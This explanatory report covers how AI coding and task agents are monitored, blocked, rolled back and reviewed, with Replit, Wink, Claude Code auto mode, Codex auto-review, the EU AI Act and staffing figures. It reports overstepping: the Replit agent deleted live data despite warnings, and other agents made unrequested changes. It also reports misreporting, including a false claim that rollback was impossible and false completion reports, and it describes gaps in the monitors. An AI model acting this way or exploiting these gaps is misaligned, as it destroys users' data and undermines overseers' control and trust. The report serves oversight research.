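A rollback saves the person from undoing changes one by one. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user request and keeps files from the 100 most recent checkpoints. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, it tracks only edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding doesn't restore files changed by a shell command, and it usually misses edits by sub-agents and changes made outside the session. A user who rewinds may end up with a mixture of old and new files. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, which records a project's history. Checkpoints also don't detect failures, so a person still has to notice the problem and decide to rewind.

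A case from July 2025 shows how that decision can go wrong. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. According to SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. After getting empty results from the database, it deleted the live data, which included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It could do this because the app used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised.

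The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, but in his own post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also says the agent had no access to that documentation, so its claim about rollback may have been a guess. Either way, a user who believed the claim could have given up on data that the software could restore.

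Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a statement reproduced by NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and said that Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. The separation probably protects users most, because it keeps live data out of reach even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that these measures would let users enforce a ban on code changes.

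Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a checkpoint now includes the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Saving code and data together is useful because old code may not work with a newer database. But restoring a live database also removes whatever customers have entered since the checkpoint.

### What undo cannot reach

A rollback works only if the system has kept the old state. Many actions change something outside that system, and the agent can at best offset them with a second action.

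| Action | What software can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Restore the saved version | Later good edits are lost |
| Deleting live data | Restore a backup | Entries made since the backup are lost |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
| Making a payment | Request a refund | The recipient may refuse or take weeks |
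| Changing a record in another company's system | Request the opposite change | The first change may have triggered other actions |
| Deleting the only backup | Nothing | The data is gone |

Corrections and refunds often need a person's judgement. Software can send a second email, but a person should probably decide how to apologise to a customer who received another customer's bill.

An agent can also destroy any backups it can reach, as in Wang and colleagues' case of the company that lost both its database and its backups. A backup protects against this only if the agent's account has no permission to delete it.

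Some heavy users of agents keep control of actions that are hard to reverse. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's customers, describes a manager at Garner Health who does not let Claude send emails or chat messages without approval. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses agents without approval prompts for his own code but reads each code review before it goes to another team. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI limits which files the agent can change and requires approval before it contacts an unfamiliar website. With limits like these, a rollback can undo more of the agent's work.

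### Redirecting an agent that has strayed

Wink, a system that Meta built for its own engineers, tries to detect failures while the agent is still working. In the paper *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of sessions that engineers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into three kinds. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested. In reasoning problems, it repeats steps without making progress. In tool call failures, it keeps giving a tool the wrong inputs or ignores the tool's errors.

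Wink uses a second model to check the agent's session record every few steps while it runs. If the model detects one of these problems, Wink adds a short list of dos and don'ts to the agent's next input, in a message that the engineer never sees. In one example, an engineer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code without the tool. Wink added an instruction to use the tool with the correct setting, and the agent did. The engineer did not have to notice the mistake, stop the agent or repeat the request.

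Nanda and colleagues measured how common the problems were in nearly 43,000 ordinary sessions. They then looked at 10,554 sessions in which Wink had intervened.

| Problem | Share of ordinary sessions | Repaired, one intervention | Repaired, several interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | 15.95% ignored instructions; 6.62% had unrequested changes | 87.83% | 78.52% |
| Reasoning problems | 5.21% | 94.29% | 73.78% |
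| Tool call failures | 14.02% | 91.63% | 87.92% |
| Any of these | 29.2% | 90.93% | 79.07% |

Overall, the agent recovered in about 85% of the sessions. A language model judged recovery by reading the next 15 steps and deciding whether the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and was making progress. Nobody checked whether the finished work was right. In a small check by hand, about 86% of the recoveries the model had counted were genuine. The false recoveries raise the estimate, but the model also counted unclear cases as failures, which lowers it.

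Some agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the agent had already corrected itself before the guidance arrived. In a separate experiment that better shows what the guidance adds, they ran the detector on two random sets of sessions and let Wink intervene in only one. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without intervention and 15.14% with it, a reduction of about a fifth.

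The effect on engineers was even smaller. In a 15-day test with Wink turned on for half of live traffic, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when it was on. The agents also used 5.3% fewer tokens, so the system seems worth having, but engineers still intervened nearly as often as they did without it.

Several things probably explain the gap between 85% and 4.2%. Most sessions had no misbehaviour for Wink to correct. Engineers also step in over problems that Wink doesn't look for, such as faulty code or false reports. Together, these two made up a large part of the complaints in Tang and colleagues' logs. And when an agent had drifted from its instructions, Wink's guidance sometimes made it stop and ask the engineer what to do, which added work.

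The team sorted a sample of failed repairs by hand and found that the most common cause of failure was the agent ignoring the guidance (37%). In another 22%, the agent ended the task too early, and in 19%, the programming environment or a tool broke down. A better detector would not fix any of these problems.

Newer models may need different guidance. Agents ignored instructions in fewer sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% versus 18.69%), but got stuck in endless loops in more (3.59% versus 2.18%). Both models are now old, so Wink's effect on current agents could be larger or smaller.

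### Checking actions before they run

Wink's guidance arrives after the step that prompted it, which is too late to stop an email from being sent or a backup from being deleted. Claude Code's auto mode, now its usual starting mode, checks risky actions before they run. It decides on each action in the person's place, and the harmful actions it blocks never need to be undone.

Most actions never reach the classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action it checks. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review and reverse those edits with version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Narrow permissions that the user has set still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python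 command.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as updating a live system, deleting large amounts of cloud storage, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It also takes into account what the user authorised. In one case Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the user had not named that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

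After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. If the agent finds one, the block takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the prompted action, so one click can end the manual review.

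Prompting the user after three blocks hands the hardest cases back to people, who often approve dangerous commands. However, such a prompt is much more likely to matter than an ordinary one, so the user has more reason to read it. In automated runs, there may be nobody to ask. Claude Code then skips the blocked action and carries on, so someone may later find that a job that looked finished is incomplete.

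#### How well the check works

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding an ordinary human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have caught very few more commands like these.

Real mistakes are harder to recognise. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped during its employees' work, and auto mode's classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite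 the project's shared history.

The miss rate depends partly on how many wrongly blocked actions the designers will accept. The classifier has a quick first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4%.

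Even if auto mode blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks could be mistakes. Suppose one action in 500 is dangerous, as in the earlier example of approval prompts. Out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would block about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. At Gusto, a software company in Vorwerck's article, about 10% of sessions included a block. The article presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but it could equally reflect false alarms. False alarms are tolerable when the agent quickly finds another way, but they become a burden when a company's unusual set-up triggers the same one every day.

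Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. People may also choose manual approval for more dangerous work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. The figures are encouraging, but they don't show that auto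 mode caused the difference.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. But auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which may make misunderstood instructions a more common cause of failure. If an agent guesses what "the old report" means and edits the wrong file inside the project, the edit will not trigger a check.

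The same gap applies to most faulty code, weakened tests and false reports, since none needs an action that the classifier would block. The classifier can also stop enforcing an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload the work) if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule when the user needs a guarantee, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

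### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted area, or sandbox. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, for example to use the internet or change files elsewhere, auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use a restricted tool |
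| Information used | Mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's messages and the output of its tools |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Approval prompts return | Codex ends the turn |
| Overstepping caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of invented cases |

The cases differ, so the last row doesn't show that Codex is better. Invented examples may be easier to recognise than mistakes from real work.

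In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user would face 3 interruptions instead of 720. These proportions depend on how tightly a company sets the limits.

Auto-review cannot detect a bad action that the sandbox already allows. If the agent is free to edit a folder, it can ruin the only copy of a file there without asking. Users also need a way to correct the reviewer when it is wrong. In Codex, they can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. OpenAI advises users who get many unnecessary reviews to add narrow permissions to the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

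### Failures among sub-agents

A main agent that hands work to sub-agents also has to recover from their failures. Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which this was possible and found 804 coordination failures across 650 of them. The most common kind, at 26.5%, was agents changing the same or related files without coordinating. In one run, a sub-agent replaced the main agent's program with a different version, and the main agent had to reconcile the two.

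In 42 cases, a sub-agent failed and the main agent neither restarted the work nor took it over. In 128, sub-agents had to stop before finishing. Kimi Code once divided 22 commands of a program among 20 sub-agents, then waited for all of them to report back. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. Time ran out before Kimi Code could combine or test their work, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

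These runs had strict time limits and nobody watching, so unfinished work was probably more common than in everyday use. A person might have noticed that the 40 minutes were running out, or allowed more time. Even so, the cases show that adding agents does not ensure that one of them will take responsibility for a failure.

Sub-agents can also repair mistakes. In one security task, a sub-agent found a mathematical requirement that the main agent used to correct its method, and the program passed every check. The same system failed without sub-agents. With sub-agents, Claude Code's success rate rose from 7.1% to 21.4% on the longest tasks, of which there were only 28, but fell from 83% to 59% on a benchmark of small fixes. The three products used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them.

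Delegating work to a sub-agent can also make an unauthorised action look authorised. The sub-agent receives its instructions from the main agent, so a check that looked only at the sub-agent's conversation would treat those instructions as the user's own. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the sub-agent starts, each action it takes, and its completed work. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached, but may ignore the warning. A user who discovers the problem later cannot rely on Claude Code's rewind to undo it, because rewind misses most sub-agents' edits.

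### Repairs that hide a fault

Automatic repair can hide a growing fault. Suppose an agent tries each step up to three times. If 10% of attempts fail at random, all three attempts will fail on one step in 1,000. At 20%, that rises to one step in 125, which few users would notice. At 50%, it is one step in eight, and what looks like a sudden breakdown has been developing for some time. Bainbridge described the same danger in automatic controllers that compensate for a fault until they no longer can.

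Wink's hidden messages have a similar drawback. If an engineer's standing instructions are confusing, Wink may correct the agent in every session without the engineer learning that the instructions need rewriting. The company pays for the extra model each time, and the engineer gets less practice at dealing with failures.

Keeping a record of repairs reduces this problem. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and Codex saves its reviews so that users can look for patterns before they change their settings. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about a company's systems, which an administrator can add. If 20 developers each lose two minutes a day to the same false block, half an hour spent correcting the settings saves more time than it took within a day. But someone has to notice from the record that the 20 interruptions have one cause.

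## How should the remaining work be presented, staffed and shared?

Software can repair or block many failures, but people still have to check finished work and decide the cases it passes to them. How well they do this depends on what they see, how much reaches them in a day, and whether they have the authority to act on what they find.

### Showing what an agent did

Most agents keep a record of their actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether a clearer record helps people find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

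In the first study, people used the ordinary record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

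The second study replaced the long record with one of three short summaries.

| Summary | Correct verdicts when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text linked to the evidence | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because it shows the agent's steps without showing how well the agent carried them out. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

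For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, so that clicking an item led to its evidence. Twelve new people judged finished tasks with this design and with the ordinary record. They gave the right verdict in 37 of 48 cases with the new design and in 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either, and that the two extra right verdicts came from no longer rejecting correct work.

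When people did catch an error, they took about 15% less time with the new design, though in such a small study that difference could be due to chance. When they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The design put a green tick on every requirement the agent reported as complete, even when the report was false. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real benefit of the design.

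The list of assumptions still seems worth having, because it shows people where the agent guessed. The ticks would be safer if they came from an independent check, such as reading the contents of the basket.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Grouping requests that have the same cause can reduce interruptions. The market research firm IDC advises finance departments to combine related alerts into a single incident and keep prominent warnings for real exceptions, Cyprus Mail reports. If a supplier changes its invoice format and 60 invoices fail to match their orders, grouping them lets an accounts clerk make one decision instead of 60. But one of the 60 may have a different problem, so a good group contains only cases that match on the details that matter, such as the supplier and the bank account, and any others are reviewed separately.

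Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent complete a logical unit of work, such as all the edits for one feature, and then show the changes together. This makes it easier to see whether related changes fit together, but it suits only work that people can still undo. Some Magentic-UI users also wanted the agent to save up its questions and ask them in one interruption.

Approving a plan also replaces many small decisions with a larger one. A 40-step task might need one approval at the start and two more for steps that are hard to reverse. Claude Code users already seem to read plans more carefully than commands. But a sound plan can go wrong in its details, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes assumed, without checking, that the agent had followed its plan. Agents also revise their plans when they meet obstacles, and participants in the Magentic-UI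 study asked to see what had changed, which would be quicker to read than a whole new plan.

### Which requests deserve attention?

Many companies have a person review the cases in which the AI system is least confident. This ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

| Action | Chance that it is wrong | Time to put it right | Average loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a shared folder | 10% | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
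| Refund a customer £30 | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Email new prices to 300 customers | 2% | 40 hours | 48 minutes |

Only the email is worth checking beforehand, although it is the action least likely to be wrong. The folder and the refund can go ahead, perhaps with a sample reviewed at the end of the week. These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough, but even a rough estimate of harm would be enough to rank the email first.

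The order in which a person answers agents' questions should also reflect urgency. Wang and colleagues modelled several agents sharing one person's attention. They note that if every waiting question needs the person and the agents have no other work to do, the person should first answer the question whose delay would do the most harm. In other cases, the best order depends on all the waiting questions together.

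#### Escalation rates for a reviewer who gets tired

Ranking requests does not determine how many a person should see. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as limited and partly used up by each request. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets actions below a threshold go ahead and escalates the rest.

Turan first assigns each mistake a penalty based on its harm: 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, escalating almost everything gives the lowest penalty on a set of 125 difficult coding actions.

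The result changes when the simulated reviewer gets tired. This reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. Its catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests reaches that minimum at the 65th. Turan's rule is to choose the threshold that lets the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those the guard allows and those the reviewer approves.

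| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The 64% and 72% figures are not suitable targets. About two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous by Turan's labels, but the share in ordinary work may be 1 in 100 or lower, so the best rate would probably be far lower too. Turan also acknowledges assuming the shape of the fatigue curve, and the simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break. Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session, so real reviewers may be much less reliable at the start than Turan's simulated one.

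The reasoning behind the rule is more useful than its numbers. Questions about harmless actions use up attention that people will need later for a dangerous one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a little direct support for this. It cites one comparison, at one setting, in which escalating selected cases detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than reviewing everything, at the same rate of false alarms.

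A fixed limit on questions is cruder but easy to apply. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested eight models on four kinds of task. Limiting an agent to one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73% compared with no limit, and a limit of three reduced it by 36%. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced it by 16%. Any such limit needs an exception for actions that are hard to reverse, because an agent that has used up its questions may otherwise guess about one.

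### What a good handover contains

An escalation takes less time if the person handling it does not have to reconstruct the case. Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers finds an invoice for €18,400 when the order was for €14,800. A poor handover would give the clerk only the invoice number, a confidence score of 62% and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". A better one would contain five things.

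| Part of the handover | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay the October invoice by Friday, without exceeding the order |
| Actions taken | Matched the invoice to the order; emailed the supplier about the difference at 10:15; no reply yet |
| Current state | A payment of €18,400 is ready but has not left the account |
| What can be undone | The clerk can cancel the payment until 4 p.m.; after that, the company would have to ask for the money back |
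| Decision needed | Pay €14,800, pay €18,400 or wait for the supplier; without an answer by 4 p.m., the agent will hold the payment |

The invoice and the order should appear next to the summary. IDC recommends showing AI-generated information beside the original documents so that people can compare them. The current state should come directly from the payment system, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done will also write a wrong summary, as happened with the shopping basket.

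People should have more options than yes or no when an agent asks for approval. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to be able to give the agent an alternative. The clerk, for example, may know that the supplier added an urgent delivery by phone, and need somewhere to enter that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that each escalation should stay linked to the state of the work when it paused. Otherwise, the clerk may approve a payment that another agent has since changed.

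The message should also include what happens if nobody replies, because people miss messages. Holding the payment is a safe default here, but waiting would be a bad default for a robotaxi in the middle of a junction.

These recommendations follow from what people in other studies failed to notice. No trial appears to have compared different ways for an agent to hand work over to a person and measured how long the person took to reach a correct decision, though such a trial would be fairly easy to run.

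### How many people, and for how long?

Suppose a shop's agents handle 2,000 refund requests a day and escalate 5% of them. At six minutes each, the 100 escalations take ten hours. If reviewers should spend no more than half of an eight-hour day on review, and be busy for no more than about 70% of that time, each can handle about 2.8 hours of escalations a day, so the shop needs four reviewers.

The spare 30% is there to absorb surges. If a faulty product doubles the escalations to 20 hours, the four reviewers can handle 16 hours between them by working without pause, and the other four hours of work must wait or go to someone else. A shop that planned for full utilisation would have hired three people, and they would fall eight hours behind.

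Companies can also change how many cases agents escalate. Wang and colleagues mention customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, whose escalation thresholds can change when staff are scarce. By Turan's reasoning, this may be safer than overloading the remaining staff. But it makes it easy to keep a team permanently understaffed, because unreviewed mistakes don't appear in the queue. A company that does this should record each change and check a sample of the cases that no longer reach a person.

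The choice of agent also affects staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day, the first system would need 96 more daily reviews, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would not expect.

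#### Google's limits on repetitive work

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, have dealt with a similar problem. The company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a 50% limit on the time a team spends on operational work such as answering alerts, handling tickets and doing manual repairs. The rest is for engineering, including work that prevents the same problems from coming back.

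Google also aims for no more than two incidents in an on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours. An engineer needs about six hours on average to find an incident's cause, repair the damage, write a report and fix the underlying bugs. A third incident would leave no time for this work, so the team would start making quick repairs and the problems would return.

When a team exceeds its workload limits, it can send the extra work back to the service's developers, who may have to join the on-call rota until the load falls. The people who can fix the cause then do some of the work it creates.

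The refund team could adopt most of this. If one unclear sentence in the refund policy causes 30 of the team's 100 daily escalations, reviewing those 30 takes three hours a day. The reviewers need the time and the authority to get that sentence rewritten. IDC expects finance staff to move from checking individual transactions to finding out why errors happen and improving the process.

Google's rules are harder to apply to agents because agents can fail without setting off an alarm. A limit on incidents doesn't cover the hours people spend looking for these hidden mistakes, so a team overseeing agents also needs a limit on review time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a particular failure gets through. A team that waits for a visible incident may therefore find out too late that its limit was too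 high.

Google also differs in that its developers and reliability engineers work for the same company. A shop that buys its agent from a supplier can complain about a recurring failure, but it cannot put the supplier's developers on its rota.

### Can friction and practice keep overseers sharp?

Limits on workload help with tiredness but do not prevent the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear. These researchers propose many remedies, mostly drawn from research on other kinds of automation, but report no trials of their own.

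| Proposal | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|
| Restrict what agents may do alone, and automate routine checks | Tested: Claude Code's automatic check blocked far more planted commands than people did |
| Give people better information for each decision | Mixed: fuller prompts helped people refuse unsafe requests, but Magentic-UI's new record did not help them catch more errors |
| Plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them | Anthropic used this to measure attention; no known trial of it as a remedy |
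| Make people think before they see or accept the agent's answer | No known trial with agents; some evidence from other AI tools |
| Require breaks, rotate tasks and divide long jobs into shifts | No known trial with agents |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | No known trial with agents |

Deliberate friction means making approval slightly harder so that people think first. The clerk might have to enter the amount they expect to pay before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what the approval assumes. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a developer who had to give one at each of 200 daily approval prompts would spend more than an hour on them, and would soon learn to type anything. Asking only about three hard-to-reverse actions a day would take a minute. Mitchell and colleagues also intend such questions mainly for high-stakes moments, and they acknowledge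 that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

Besides measuring attention, planted errors might keep people reading, because readers would no longer learn that nearly every prompt is safe. In the earlier example of 200 prompts a day, a careful reader needed about two hours to find each dangerous one. With two harmless fakes added each day, the reader would find something about every 21 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results of this kind of monitoring to judge employees, and that people may learn to spot the fakes instead of real problems.

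They argue that an advantage of breaks, rotation and planted errors is that they do not rely on the overseer's judgement at the time. A tired person may not notice being tired, but can still go home when a scheduled shift ends. This is a good reason to try such measures, though it does not show how long a shift should be.

Whether skill practice is worthwhile depends on the job. A half-day without AI every two weeks takes 5% of working time, which seems reasonable for someone who must take over a live system when the agent fails, but excessive for someone who uses an agent to draft slides. Google's reliability engineers practise on simulated incidents because engineers whose systems rarely fail can lose touch with how those systems work. In the closest evidence from agents, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more silent faults after seeing how their first solutions performed.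 This suggests that regularly showing people which failures they missed could be a quick form of practice.

### Responsibility without authority

All these remedies assume that the overseer can act on what they find. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a case where the overseer can do so only formally. A computer adviser gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject a solution they had little part in working out.

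Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority, and expected people to escape it in one of two ways, neither of which separates good advice from bad. Some would always reject the machine's advice, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others would stop deciding for themselves and always accept it, particularly where wrongly overruling the machine would have serious consequences.

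A human specialist who receives a referral usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility for the case, and acts as the main problem solver. An agent's overseer, by contrast, often gets the problem after the agent has made most of the choices. Woods quotes an account of circuit designers whose software laid out a circuit but left five wires unconnected. The designers didn't know why the program had placed anything where it did, so they had to rethink the problem from the beginning to finish the job.

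A user could avoid the bind by solving each problem independently and comparing the answers. But this takes about as long as doing the work alone, which removes most of the reason for using an agent.

### What researchers saw in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a modern version of the problem. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks to an acceptable scientific standard.

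In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its numbers fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. When they examined how the agent had reached the numbers, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with different flies the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

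In a second case, one well-chosen plot let the lead researcher check an analysis of a fly's walking at a glance, without reading the agent's record. The plot showed the fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they did not, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen when one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one.

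Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in early enough to make a difference. They say developers mostly provide ways to step in, such as a pause button, and neglect what people need in order to know when to press it. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others did more to cause.

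The recommendations divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should make it easy to trace each part of a result to the steps behind it, explain what the controls do, and show information that suits the user and the task. Deployers should obtain access to logs and the right to an independent review after an incident. They should also give overseers time and training, and decide who may stop an agent or refuse its output.

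The fieldwork is good evidence that a correct result can hide a bad method, but it can't show how often this happens. These scientists tested agents as their job, so they had a reason to look closely that many users lack. Passi also co-wrote both the interview study of developers and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

The recommendations to deployers look stronger than some of those to builders, because an overseer plainly needs time and authority. One recommendation to builders is to make results traceable to their steps, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built something close to this, and their participants caught no more errors with it.

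### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this division into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

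The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work.

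The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

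Many agents will fall outside the oversight duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that helps a university choose its students would probably be covered, while the invoice agent and most coding agents probably would not. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is clear.

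Even where the duties apply, neither article sets a maximum number of cases per overseer or a minimum time for each. A company could appoint a trained person with full authority and then send them 500 cases a day, and it would be debatable whether they had the "necessary support". *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, although the Act asks providers to make overseers aware that they may trust the system too much, it does not deal adequately with the designs and working conditions that cause this.

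### Who should bear the cost?

When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT, it told users that "you're always in control", a line Passi and Singh quote. One can reasonably argue that this control makes users responsible. They choose the task, set the permissions and receive the benefit. Often only they know what a good result is. One Magentic-UI user asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that one of the six was missing, and decided that five were enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the first result, and a developer cannot guarantee that a result will satisfy a user whose goal changes.

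Making developers pay for every disappointing result could also make agents worse to use. The cheapest way for developers to protect themselves might be to have agents ask permission for everything, which would shift the work back to users, who would have to answer more prompts.

The main argument for moving recovery work to developers is that one repair can save time for many users. Suppose a fault in a popular agent wastes 15 minutes a month for each of its 100,000 users. Together they lose 25,000 hours a month, so a repair that took the developer 2,000 hours would save more time than it took within three days. But no single user loses enough time to do more than work around the fault, and the developer loses nothing directly unless users leave. Developers also choose the default settings and can see patterns across many users that no individual can.

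Deployers control how much work each overseer gets and whether a good decision to stop an agent counts against the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and giving the job of approving an agent's work to people who don't benefit when it goes through. Some of the burden also falls on people who never chose to use the agent, such as San Francisco's emergency dispatchers, and holding users responsible does not help them.

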